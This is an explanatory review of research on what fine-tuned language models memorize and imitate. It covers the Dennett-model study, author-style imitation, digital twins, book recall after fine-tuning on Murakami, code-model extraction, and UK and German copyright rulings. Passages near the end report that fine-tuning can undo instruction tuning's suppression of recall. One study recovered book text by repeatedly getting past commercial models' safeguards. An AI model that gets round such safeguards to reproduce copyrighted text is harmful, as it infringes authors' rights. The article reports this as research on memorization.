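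Dennett then wrote answers to ten questions on subjects such as free will, God and animal suffering. The researchers asked the model the same questions and kept four answers to each. They discarded answers that were too short, one that discussed Dennett in the third person and one that might offend, but they did not select for quality.

Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work saw all five answers to each question and tried to pick his. They succeeded 51% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, and the researchers had expected at least 80%. Readers of a philosophy blog, most of them with advanced degrees in the subject, scored about the same, at 48%. Members of the public, few of whom had heard of Dennett, scored 24%, which is not reliably better than guessing.

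Some of the experts' success came from a superficial clue. They did best on questions about the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, whom Dennett called "Dave" and "Jerry" while the model nearly always used surnames. On whether a robot could have beliefs, only five experts chose Dennett's answer, while 11 chose one of the model's. Dennett had written that today's smart machines lack beliefs because they can't act on them. This was hard to reconcile with his earlier work, and he later wished he had added a sentence. The experts were comparing each answer with what they had read of Dennett's work, and the model's answers to this question matched his books better than his own did. A high score on this test therefore doesn't show whether a model predicts what Dennett would say or repeats what he had already said.

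### The check for copying

Schwitzgebel and colleagues checked the model's answers for copying with Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, after adding the training texts to its comparison collection. Turnitin reported 5% overall similarity, which is ordinary for original work, and marked no passage as similar to the training texts. Because Turnitin's method is secret, the researchers also searched the model's 3,240 words for every run of six or more words shared with the training texts, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and found 21.

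Several of these strings overlap, so the 21 strings come from about 13 phrases. For example, one string is "is organized in such a way that it", and three others are parts of it. The longest string is 11 words and refers to Dennett's "new book" *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. Most of the rest are stock phrases, such as "of course it begs the question" and "to fall into the trap of".

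People also reuse their favourite phrases, so Dennett's own new answers are a useful comparison. In 745 words, he repeated the title of a famous paper about frogs' eyes, a line from Hobbes and "has a lot to do with the". The model's answers shared 124 different five-word sequences with his earlier writing and Dennett's shared 18, or about 38 and 24 per thousand words. The model therefore reused Dennett's phrasing roughly 1.6 times as often as he did, and the researchers suggest that it may in some respects be a "supernormal" Dennett.

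The check is good evidence that the model didn't recite long passages when it answered these ten questions. Even the longest match is far shorter than the 37 words or so that extraction tests usually require. But the check gives little information about what the model had stored, because the questions were new. The researchers did not run an extraction test on passages from the books. They also did not run the same count on answers from GPT-3 without fine-tuning, which would have shown how many of the shared phrases it already used.

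Matching words also misses information that a model repeats in different words. Asked about free will, the model wrote that it was working on a book entitled *Freedom Evolves*, which would appear next year, and that the first chapter was on its web site. The book came out in 2003, nearly two decades before the fine-tuning. None of the 21 strings occurs in this answer, so it passes the check, but general patterns in Dennett's thinking would not supply such an outdated detail about his career. The most likely source is an interview or article from about 2002, although the model could have attached the title to a stock announcement of a forthcoming book. Searching the training texts for early mentions of *Freedom Evolves* would probably show which happened. The "new book" in the 11-word string is also out of date, since *Intuition Pumps* was published in 2013, but in that case the wording matched.

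### Opinions that don't match the voice

The *Freedom Evolves* answer also promised to discuss "the illusion of free will", an odd phrase for a philosopher who argued that people have free will. Other answers contradicted Dennett outright. One called consciousness one of the "great unmeasured forces in the universe". Another said that chimpanzees were very unlikely to suffer and compared treating animals humanely to treating a stone well. The experts gave both answers an average rating of 1.2 on a scale from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5.

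Members of the public rated how much each answer sounded like a real philosopher. They gave the model's answer about consciousness 3.59, compared with an average of 3.11 for Dennett's real answers. The model could evidently sound like a philosopher while misrepresenting Dennett's views, and only a reader who already knew those views would notice.

The model could give answers that fit Dennett's views without having learned them from his books. The experts' favourite answer on free will, which 11 of them chose over Dennett's own, began by distinguishing kinds of freedom. Philosophers who, like Dennett, think free will is compatible with determinism commonly draw this distinction, so GPT-3 could have learned it from any introduction to the subject.

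### Imitating thirty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger experiment, focused on style. It recruited 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. For each of 50 well-known authors, three of these writers wrote an imitation of up to 450 words, using a description of a passage by the author, a description of the author's style and 20 sample excerpts. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all leading models in 2024, received the same instructions.

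The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained each copy to turn the descriptions back into the excerpts. They left out the passage each copy would later have to imitate.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. They chose the one that was better written or, when shown the original passage, the one closer to it in style. The table gives the odds ratio for choosing the AI excerpt, followed by the corresponding share of choices.

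| | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, closer in style | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Trained writers, better written | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| General readers, closer in style | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| General readers, better written | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than they were. Each one divides the odds that readers chose the AI excerpt by the odds that they chose the human one. With only two options, these odds are reciprocals, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. A ratio of 8.16 means that readers preferred the AI excerpt by about 2.9 to 1. That is still a reversal from the earlier result, in which the trained writers rejected excerpts from the prompted models about 70% of the time.

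For 29 of the 30 authors, readers preferred the fine-tuned model's style to that of the human imitators. However, each model supplied only one excerpt, which the researchers paired with three human ones, so the results for fine-tuning are based on 30 AI excerpts.

Training on more text did not clearly increase the gain from fine-tuning. One model trained on two books by Tony Tulathimutte and another on 22 by Haruki Murakami, but across all 30 authors the correlation between the amount of text and the gain was below 0.1, so two books may be enough to learn a style. However, the researchers trained for only one epoch on Murakami and three other authors with many or long books, and for three epochs on everyone else. Repeating the largest collections fewer times could have hidden some benefit of having more text.

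Fine-tuning may also have helped by removing the usual chatbot style, including its clichés. An AI detector flagged 97% of the excerpts from prompted models and only 3% of those from fine-tuned ones, and the trained writers tended to reject prompted excerpts that the detector rated as more machine-like. Training on any good novelist might have the same effect, so a model fine-tuned on a different author would have been a useful control.

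*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a follow-up with 131 general readers and a majority verdict on each pair. It uses the same experiment, so it isn't an independent replication. By this count, the trained writers preferred the human excerpt for quality in 82.7% of pairs when the models were only prompted, and the AI excerpt in 62% after fine-tuning. The paper also adds interviews with 21 of the writers, who had by then learned which excerpts were AI-generated. One worried that they had looked mainly for readability and so had chosen an easier text over a more distinctive one. If others did the same, the judgments of quality partly measure readability.

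### How much the imitations copied

Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured how much of each excerpt written by a fine-tuned model consisted of phrases from the author's books, apparently counting runs of at least five words. The share ranged from zero for five authors, including George Saunders and Ottessa Moshfegh, to 10.2% for Kazuo Ishiguro. A higher share didn't always mean longer shared phrases. The excerpt in Ishiguro's style had 20 shared words in four phrases, or about five words each. The excerpt in Colson Whitehead's style had a lower share, 9.2%, but its 30 shared words came in two phrases, so at least one was 15 words or longer.

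Some of this overlap can be explained by the prompt, because its description already contained some of the words. Counting the overlap in the human imitators' excerpts, which were based on the same descriptions, would show how much. Two other steps probably reduced the measured overlap. The researchers generated a new excerpt when a model reproduced wording from the original passage, and they had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward phrasing before anyone judged the result. The figures describe the texts that readers saw, and a fine-tuned model's unfiltered and unedited output may contain more copying.

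The original passage was left out of fine-tuning, but the novel may have been in GPT-4o's pretraining data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that fine-tuning can make models reproduce books they memorized in pretraining, though Cooper rejects its headline claims.

### Style without earlier reading

A model trained from scratch on one author has no earlier training on other writers. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of GPT-2 this way for eight authors, including Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. Each model was trained on 643,041 tokens by its author, with one book held back. They then measured every model's loss on the held-back books.

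In all ten repetitions, which used different training samples and held-back books, the model trained on an author's other books predicted the held-back book better than the other models did. The models had never seen these books, so this is generalization in the strict sense. The same method attributed the disputed fifteenth Oz book to Ruth Plumly Thompson instead of L. Frank Baum, as earlier scholarship had.

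A model could pass this test by learning names and settings, such as Oz, without learning anything about sentences. To find out what the models relied on, the researchers repeated the training on altered texts:

| What remained of the text | Authors reliably distinguished |
|---|---|
| Everything | 8 of 8 |
| Content words, such as "witch" or "carriage" | 6 of 8 |
| Function words, such as "the" or "of" | 5 of 8 |
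| Only the part of speech of each word | 3 of 8 |

The result for function words is the most informative because these words carry almost no information about a book's subject. Five of the authors were recognizable from how they used these words and where they placed them. Vocabulary and subject matter still contributed, and the held-back books were usually in the same genre as the training books.

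The models probably had enough capacity to store their training text. Their dimensions imply about eight million parameters, which at 3.6 bits each could hold nearly three times the text's size of at most 10 million bits. But the researchers stopped training when the loss reached 3.0, which corresponds to a probability of about 5% for the correct token. At that loss, a model has about a 1 in 10⁶⁵ chance of reproducing a typical 50-token passage. A model can therefore learn an author's style well before it can recite the author's sentences, much as image generators make new faces before they begin to copy. The researchers did not test longer training, and a few repeated phrases could be far easier to reproduce than the average passage.

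### Style and facts tested separately

In *Exploring Fact Memorization and Style Imitation in LLMs Using QLoRA*, Vyborov, Osypenko and Sotnyk (2024) fine-tuned Mistral-7B on up to two megabytes of interviews with Elon Musk, using LoRA on a compressed version of the model. They tested style imitation and fact memorization separately.

The style test used 169 exchanges from interviews outside the training set. GPT-3.5 judged which of two models' replies was closer in style to Musk's real one. A model fine-tuned on about one megabyte of interviews, half of it in Musk's own words, beat the original model in 57% of judgments. More text or a second epoch did not consistently widen that lead. The lead is modest, but it shows that the model had learned something that carried over to new conversations.

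To test the models' knowledge of facts, the researchers had ChatGPT extract 62 facts from three 2023 interviews and write a question and answer for each. They trained one model only on older interviews and two others on both the older and the newer ones, in different orders. GPT-3.5 compared each reply with the expected answer, and the researchers calculated an F1 score, which combines the share of expected facts that a model gave with the share of its statements that were correct. Adding the interviews that contained the answers improved the score by only about one percentage point, which was within the margin of error.

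All the fine-tuned models beat the original Mistral by 7 to 11 points, including the one that never saw the 2023 interviews. Vyborov and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning taught the models facts that Musk repeats across interviews, but the models may have scored better because they said less. By the paper's counts, the original and fine-tuned models all gave about half of the expected facts, and the original made nearly twice as many statements that weren't in the expected answer.

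Too little repetition is a better explanation than lack of space for the failure to learn new facts. Every sentence Musk speaks is an example of his style, but a fact from one interview may appear in only one wording, and Allen-Zhu and Li found that models often can't use facts learned that way to answer questions. Lack of space is an unlikely reason because two megabytes are at most 16 million bits, and Tan and colleagues estimate that a mid-sized LoRA adapter on a model of this size can hold about 80 million. For rare facts, Vyborov and colleagues recommend looking up the relevant text and putting it in the prompt.

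### Digital twins

Many developers of digital twins, models meant to answer as a particular person would, put the person's interview or survey answers in the prompt. Such a twin can repeat those answers without having memorized them, unlike a clone fine-tuned on someone's private messages. A useful test must therefore ask for answers that are not in the prompt.

In the best-known experiment, Park and colleagues had digital twins answer questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion poll. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers divided the share of a person's answers that the twin matched by the share that the person repeated two weeks later. If someone repeats 80% of their answers and the twin matches 66%, the twin scores 0.83.

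*Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports an average score of about 0.83 for twins based on interviews, which rose to 0.86 when survey answers were added. Twins that received only demographic details, such as age and sex, scored 0.74, so most of the apparent success didn't depend on knowing the individual. In economic games, where people make choices about money, the score was 0.66.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes other twins that matched 71.7% of people's answers, or about 88% of the human benchmark, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects studied. Twins can therefore answer individual questions fairly accurately and still misrepresent how people behave in an experiment.

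A digital twin can also be highly accurate without distinguishing one person from another. If 80 of 100 people choose 4 on a seven-point scale and the rest choose 6, a twin that always answers 4 is right 80% of the time. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found this problem in predictions of personality scores. Many models had low average error because their predictions stayed close to the population's typical scores or to the models' own default assumptions. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits.

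*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) includes a measure that would detect a twin that gives everyone the same answer. The measure is the slope of the line when the twin's error, meaning its answer minus the person's, is plotted against the person's answer. A perfect twin has a slope of zero. A twin that gives everyone the same answer has a slope of −1, because its error falls by one point for every point that the person's answer rises.

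Twins can thus predict some new answers, and knowing the individual makes them modestly more accurate. But some questions only require a twin to restate a view the person has already given. Someone who has told an interviewer that they distrust the government, for example, will probably give a similar answer when a survey asks about confidence in Congress. No study appears to have sorted test questions by how closely they resemble those the person has already answered, which would show how quickly accuracy drops as the questions become less similar.

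## Whole books recalled after fine-tuning on one novelist

Fine-tuning a model on one novelist's work can make it reproduce passages from other writers' books. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned three large models on the novels of Haruki Murakami. The models then reproduced long passages by Margaret Atwood, Neil Gaiman and other writers whose books were not in the fine-tuning data.

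### Testing books outside the fine-tuning data

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn plot summaries into prose in an author's style, as a commercial writing assistant might. They then gave the models summaries of excerpts from other books, collected 100 samples for each excerpt and compared the samples with the book.

The researchers tested 81 books by 47 authors. For 15 of the authors, they held out one book at a time and fine-tuned models on the author's other books, which gave 30 test books. A model that reproduces a sentence from a held-out book may have learned the author's habits of phrasing from the others. For the remaining 51 books, by 32 authors, the researchers used models fine-tuned only on Murakami's books, which could not have taught the models how Atwood or Gaiman writes.

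### What coverage measures

Liu and colleagues measured copying by coverage, the share of a book's words that fall within a run of five or more words that also appears in at least one sample. They ignored punctuation and left out phrases already in the summary.

Coverage can be high even when no single sample copies much. Suppose a novel contains the sentence "She put the kettle on and waited for the rain to stop before calling him." One sample contains "put the kettle on and", and another contains "waited for the rain to stop". Together they cover 11 of the 15 words, or 73%, although neither sample copies more than six words in a row. The samples for a book add up to roughly 100 times its length, and the researchers compared each one with the entire book, so short matches had many chances to occur.

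Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.36%, and its longest run was 26 words. After fine-tuning on Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% on the other authors' books, compared with 35.2% for models fine-tuned on an author's own books. The other authors' books include many more bestsellers, so the higher average doesn't mean that Murakami's novels work better for fine-tuning.

Most of the coverage came from short runs. The table assigns each covered word to the longest run that contains it.

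| Length of run | Fine-tuned on Murakami, tested on others | Fine-tuned and tested on the same author |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10 to 19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20 to 49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

Only about 2.7% of the words in an average book (5.6% of 48.5%), or one in 37, were in runs of 50 words or more.

To see how much coverage arises by chance, the researchers compared books with unrelated text. On average, one book covered only 0.9% of an unrelated one, but samples that fine-tuned models had written for a different book covered 11.1%. This is higher than the 7.36% that GPT-4o covered of the right book before fine-tuning, probably because fine-tuned models write like ordinary novelists, while GPT-4o's usual prose is too ornate to share many phrases with them. Some of the increase after fine-tuning therefore comes from a change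 in style.

Even 11.1% is probably too low a baseline, because a model writing about the same scene and characters will match more of the author's phrases than one writing about a different story. A novel published after the models' training cut-offs would have shown how much overlap occurs without exposure to the book, but all 81 test books came out before those dates.

Long runs are much better evidence of memorization, as the results for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on Murakami show:

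| Book | Coverage before | Coverage after | Longest run in one sample | Runs over 20 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 394 words | 249 |
| *Twilight* | 9.9% | 85.9% | 462 words | 899 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 467 words | 485 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 425 words | 551 |
| *The Love Hypothesis* | 5.2% | 43.0% | 17 words | 0 |
| *The Testaments* | 5.6% | 37.4% | 31 words | 2 |

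Coverage of *The Love Hypothesis*, a romance by Ali Hazelwood, reached 43%, although no sample contained more than 17 consecutive words from the novel. A passage usually has to be at least about 37 words long to count as reproduced, so by that standard the model reproduced none of the book. Coverage can't show whether the model stored parts of the novel or combined common romantic phrases with details from the summaries.

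At the opposite extreme, reproduced runs of 50 words or more made up 68.9% of Gaiman's children's novel *Coraline*, which neither chance nor skilled imitation can explain. The figure was 43.6% for both *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*, and 41.6% for Gemini's samples of *Sapiens*.

According to the paper's abstract, fine-tuned models reproduced up to 85–90% of a book. That figure is accurate for coverage but overstates word-for-word recall, which supports Cooper's objection to the paper's headline claims. Some of the longest reported blocks also combine text from several samples. The longest for *The Hunger Games* is 3,761 words, about eight times as long as the longest block from any single sample. Even by a strict count, the models reproduced more than two fifths of four well-known books.

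For some books, Gemini's results are probably too low. Google's filter often blocked the output and returned only a notice that named the book.

### Tracing the text to pretraining

The fine-tuning data for the 51 books contained none of the passages the models reproduced, so the models must have stored them before fine-tuning. The researchers checked this in several ways.

The researchers first repeated the experiment with five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors. Coverage of each book differed by only about 3% from coverage with the Murakami-trained models, with a correlation of 0.98. The measures based on long runs varied more, by 15 to 21%, because the longest run depends on a single sample. How much a model recited depended mainly on the test book and hardly at all on which novelist it had trained on.

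Differences between books by the same author also count against an explanation based on style. After fine-tuning on Murakami, GPT-4o produced 551 separate runs of more than 20 words from *The Handmaid's Tale* but only two from *The Testaments*, Atwood's sequel. It produced 106 from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *Between the World and Me* and one from his novel *The Water Dancer*. A model that had only become good at writing like Atwood or Coates should have reproduced about as much of one book as the other.

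The summaries could in principle have revealed the original text, because they followed its sentence order and kept the characters' names. To test this, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each summary resembled its excerpt in wording, names and meaning. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, none of these measures correlated above 0.09 with the length of the longest match.

Many of the recited passages came from outside the excerpt that the summary described. Among GPT-4o's runs of more than 20 words, 39.9% came from elsewhere in the book, compared with 21.1% for Gemini and 14.3% for DeepSeek. These passages were usually on a related subject. For example, one summary of *The Remains of the Day* describes the narrator, a butler, arguing with a colleague about whether dignity can be learned. DeepSeek responded with a long passage from several pages later, in which the butler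 defines dignity. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to the same excerpt.

The excerpts that the models recited out of place were 4.4 times as likely as random ones to be among the tenth of the book most similar to the summary. This supports the claim that related content makes recall more likely. It doesn't show how the parameters store the text, so it doesn't establish Liu and colleagues' stronger conclusion that models store books as a network of associations, in which a theme or an author's name can lead to the exact words.

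### Woolf's novels and synthetic stories

The researchers next fine-tuned the models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, and separately on machine-written stories. They tested both versions only on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Woolf led the models to reproduce about as much of the book as training on Murakami had. Training on the same number of synthetic stories as Murakami examples raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long runs of its text.

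The paper attributes this difference to pretraining. Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' pretraining data and the machine-written stories were not, so training on Woolf may help a model recall other text it stored during pretraining. In support, the paper cites Kotha and Liang, who found that repeating pretraining data during fine-tuning brings back knowledge from pretraining, even when the new task is unrelated.

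But the synthetic stories also differ from Woolf in style. A model trained on them learns to write simple, machine-like prose, in which a paragraph of Atwood would be out of place. Training on Woolf or Murakami moves it toward the prose of published novels, and the continuations it has learned best in that style may be passages from real books. Fine-tuning on good new novels absent from the model's earlier training data would help separate the two explanations. If the model still reproduced Atwood's text, familiarity with the fine-tuning data could not be the reason.

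This uncertainty is only about why the fine-tuning triggered the recitation. Neither Murakami's novels nor Woolf's contain *The Handmaid's Tale*, so the recited text came from pretraining under either explanation.

### Recall that instruction tuning had hidden

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Developers then usually apply instruction tuning, which trains the model to answer requests and can make it less likely to recite copyrighted text. Outsiders can't test the base versions of GPT-4o or Gemini, but Meta published both versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers could measure recall of the same books at each stage.

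The base model's coverage reached 92%. After instruction tuning, coverage ranged from 10.5% to 24.5% across the books, not far above the level the researchers found for unrelated text. Fine-tuning on Murakami raised it to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning data was entirely in English.

This is the most direct evidence in the paper, because it shows that the base model could already recite the books before any fine-tuning on a novelist. Instruction tuning hid most of that ability, and fine-tuning on Murakami's novels brought much of it back. The narrow data therefore triggered the reproduction of text the model had already memorized. Anyone who tested only the instruction-tuned version would have found little sign of the books.

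At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model of this size could in principle store more than 600,000 novels, so it is unsurprising that it retained a few dozen popular books after further training.

Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model reproduce memorized text, and researchers have found the opposite effect with source code. When it does, someone who fine-tunes a model to write like one novelist might unknowingly publish a paragraph by another. A check like the one on the Dennett model, which compared answers only with Dennett's own writing, would miss that paragraph. To catch it, the check would have to include books that the user never supplied.

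### How whole books entered the models

The developers of the three models have not published their full training data, so how the books got into it is less certain. Popular books are widely quoted and reposted online, and Liu and colleagues found that coverage rose with a book's number of ratings on the review site Goodreads (rank correlation 0.70). In Hubble, where the researchers set the number of copies of each passage, a book's popularity made little difference. This suggests that popular books are easier to recall mainly because the web contains more copies of their text.

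To test whether the web could explain all of the recall, the researchers searched two web collections, totaling more than eight trillion tokens, for the 50 longest runs from each book. An average of 61% of a book's runs were missing when every character had to match, but only 26% were missing when the search ignored capital letters and punctuation. Many of the "missing" passages were online with different capitalization or punctuation, such as straight quotation marks instead of curly ones. One passage from *Divergent* counted as missing in both searches even though a web page contained it, because unrelated text broke it up.

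Among runs longer than 150 words, about 13% were missing from the two web collections even under the looser rule. The researchers also found 80 of the 81 books in Books3 or Library Genesis, two collections of pirated books. They regard this as strong circumstantial evidence that some of the models were trained on complete pirated copies. The evidence is suggestive, but the two web collections don't cover the whole web, and finding a book in a pirated collection doesn't show that a particular developer used it.

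Shared sources would also explain why the three models recalled much the same text. Coverage by book correlated at 0.90 or higher between every pair of models. The overlap in which words two models reproduced was 90 to 97% of the overlap between repeated samples from a single model.

### Recall without fine-tuning

Other researchers have extracted books without fine-tuning the models. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* describes a 2025 study in which Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues tested 50 books on 17 open models. They supplied passages from the books and calculated how likely each model was to continue them correctly. Some models had memorized entire books almost word for word.

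In 2026, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues extended this work to commercial models, whose internal probabilities outsiders cannot inspect. They too recovered parts of books, by repeatedly trying to get past the models' safeguards and then continuing to ask for more of the text.

Both methods begin with actual text from the book, while the models fine-tuned on Murakami received only summaries. A prefix from a novel can get a model to produce a passage that it would never produce for an ordinary request, so the two kinds of test may find different passages. But these studies independently support the conclusion about where the text is stored, because a model that can recite a book without any fine-tuning on novels can't have learned it from fine-tuning data.

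### What courts have decided about stored text

In 2023, OpenAI told the US Copyright Office that its models "do not store copies of the information that they learn from", and Google made a similar statement. The experiments on books contradict this as a general claim, but they don't settle whether stored text legally counts as a copy.

American courts have so far focused more on what models produce. In two 2025 cases, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, judges accepted that training on books could be fair use, an exception in US law that allows some copying without permission. The *Bartz* ruling did not extend that exception to Anthropic's use of pirated copies, and the company later settled. According to Liu and colleagues, a key factor in both cases was the lack of evidence that the models reproduced the authors' books.

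They argue that recall after fine-tuning could change this. In the Google Books case, an appeals court accepted the scanning of whole books partly because Google kept the scans secure. If a customer can get around a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, a court might find the stored books less secure than Google's scans. The argument is reasonable, but much depends on how easily an ordinary user could get a readable book this way. Long passages of *Coraline* might replace the novel for some readers, but samples that cover *The Love Hypothesis* in scraps of five to 17 words would not.

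In Europe, two rulings from November 2025 dealt directly with whether a model contains copies, and reached opposite results.

The first, on November 4, was *Getty Images v Stability AI* in the High Court in London. Getty, a picture agency, had sued the maker of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty admitted that there was no evidence that the training had taken place in the UK, and it withdrew that part of its case (Tobitt, 2025). The remaining copyright question, summarized in Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported or dealt in. The judge, Joanna Smith, dismissed the claim because Stable Diffusion does not itself store its training data.

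This finding agrees with research on image generators for most pictures, since the generators rarely copy from large collections without duplicates. The exceptions include pictures that Stable Diffusion had memorized, which Zhang and colleagues used to test their detector. Liu and colleagues think the court might have decided differently if it had seen proof of copies in the model. Such proof would also matter outside Britain, because a developer who trains a model in a country that permits it could still face claims wherever the company distributes that model.

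Getty has taken a different approach on appeal, arguing that something can be an "infringing copy" even if nobody made an actual copy. The High Court gave it permission to appeal on this point in December 2025. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that Getty would argue its case in the Court of Appeal that week. If the court accepts Getty's reading, copyright owners in the UK may not need to prove memorization.

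The second ruling, in *GEMA v OpenAI*, came a week after the first. GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced in response to simple questions about a song's words or chorus. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics in training. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court found the lyrics too long and complex for ChatGPT to have reproduced them by coincidence. It concluded that the model's parameters contained the lyrics in a form that the law treats as a copy. The court rejected OpenAI's argument that GEMA had to identify the specific data inside the model.

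Much as in an extraction test, the court inferred that the models had stored the text because chance could not explain their output. Nobody had to locate the text among billions of parameters. The court also rejected OpenAI's argument that users are responsible for what the chatbot writes. RTÉ reports that the court awarded compensation both for the copies in the models and for those in the outputs.

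The British and German rulings conflict less on the law than their results suggest, because the courts had different evidence. The Munich court had nine recognizable texts that the model reproduced when prompted. Getty had dropped its claims about outputs, so the London court had to consider the model largely apart from anything it could reproduce.

In July 2026, the same Munich court ruled against Suno, the maker of a music-generating model, in another case GEMA had brought. Rath (2026), in *Klage der Gema*, reports that Suno must pay damages. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court again treated memorization in a model as copying, and compared it to JPEG and MP3 files, which store a work without keeping every detail. The comparison fits passages that a model can reproduce, but fits material it has only learned from much less well.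 GEMA had brought this case and *GEMA v OpenAI* before the same chamber of the court, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, so the second ruling does not independently confirm the first.

OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to MME (2026), which expects the case could eventually reach the European Union's highest court. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* listed the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in May 2026. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU court has suggested Google could be liable when Gemini's answers infringe copyright. Such liability would depend on the model's output, whether or not its parameters count as a copy.

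## Fine-tuning on a collection of source code

Licence headers, lists of imports and standard comments recur in thousands of projects, so a model can reproduce them without having seen the particular file being tested. This makes it especially important for extraction tests on source code to include a baseline from a model that wasn't trained on the test files. Salerno, Al-Kaswan and Izadi (2025), in *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?*, provide this baseline by running the same test before and after fine-tuning.

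### Subtracting the baseline

The researchers fine-tuned StarCoder2, a family of open code models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters, training each model for three epochs on 20,000 Java files. The files came from repositories under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. StarCoder2's developers had left such code out of pretraining, and the makers of the Java collection had removed near-copies of pretraining files from it. Each model before fine-tuning is therefore a good baseline for a model that has not seen the files.

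The researchers grouped passages by how often they occurred in the 20,000 files and drew 1,000 from each group. They gave the model 100 tokens of each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced exactly the next 50. The table shows the smallest model's extraction rates, followed by the gain for each model in percentage points.

| Occurrences in the fine-tuning data | Before (3 billion) | After (3 billion) | Gain (3 billion) | Gain (7 billion) | Gain (15 billion) |
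|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4% | 4.9% | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 2 | 6.5% | 23.7% | 17.2 | 18.1 | 27.7 |
| 3 | 12.2% | 45.1% | 32.9 | 34.8 | 41.7 |
| More than 3 | 26.3% | 63.1% | 36.8 | 32.9 | 30.9 |

The smallest model completed 26.3% of the most duplicated passages before fine-tuning and 63.1% after, so fine-tuning accounts for 36.8 percentage points. Ignoring the baseline would also overstate the effect of extra copies. After fine-tuning, the completion rate was 18 points higher for passages that occurred more than three times than for those that occurred three times, but the gain from fine-tuning was only about four points larger. The most duplicated passages were already easier to complete before fine-tuning, which accounts for the other 14 points.

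Subtraction doesn't make the groups fully comparable, because programmers decided what to copy, and the code they copy may also be easier to learn. In Hubble, the researchers avoided this problem by choosing the number of copies at random.

The gain of 368 passages is also a net figure, since fine-tuning may have made the model lose some of the 263 passages it could complete before. If it lost 50 of them, 418 of the 631 passages it completed afterwards would be new. Comparing the two models passage by passage would give the exact number of new passages.

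### What the models stored

Two of the researchers sorted the passages that occurred three times by content. The smallest model completed these shares of them after fine-tuning:

| Content | Passages | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | 284 | 65% |
| Data tables, such as lists of codes and their meanings | 117 | 46% |
| Documentation | 291 | 36% |
| Program logic | 223 | 25% |

Licences come first in this table, but the model could already complete many of them before fine-tuning. Of the 120 sorted passages it completed then, 107 were licences, and fine-tuning raised the rate for licences by only 27 points. The other 13 passages came from the remaining kinds of content, so the rate rose by at least 35 points for data tables, 31 for documentation and 19 for program logic. The larger rise for data tables is more worrying for a company, since licence texts are public and a table of customers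 or server addresses may not be.

Salerno and colleagues concluded that smaller models are more prone to leak fine-tuning data and advise companies to prefer larger ones, but the smallest model gained most only on passages that occurred more than three times. On all other passages, the largest model gained most, which is consistent with Hubble, where the larger model needed fewer copies to memorize a passage. The smallest model's lead on highly duplicated passages shrank to 0.2 points when the prompt had 200 tokens of context instead of 100, with the smallest model gaining 44.3 points and the largest 44.1.

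### Why Java reduced recall and novels increased it

The researchers also tested 1,000 Java passages that each appeared more than three times in StarCoder2's pretraining data. Before fine-tuning, the largest model completed 45.5% of them from a 100-token prompt. After three epochs of fine-tuning on other Java files, it completed 15.5%, and nearly all of the drop came in the first epoch. The rate still fell from 42% to 17% when licences were excluded, so they don't explain the result.

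Fine-tuning on Murakami's novels had the opposite effect and made models recite books they had stored in pretraining. The two experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Novels | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Trained to answer requests, with much of its recall hidden | Base model, with its recall intact |
| Fine-tuning data | Published novels, probably familiar from pretraining | Files kept out of pretraining |
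| Prompt | A plot summary | 100 tokens of the original file |
| Attempts | 100 samples per excerpt | One greedy completion |
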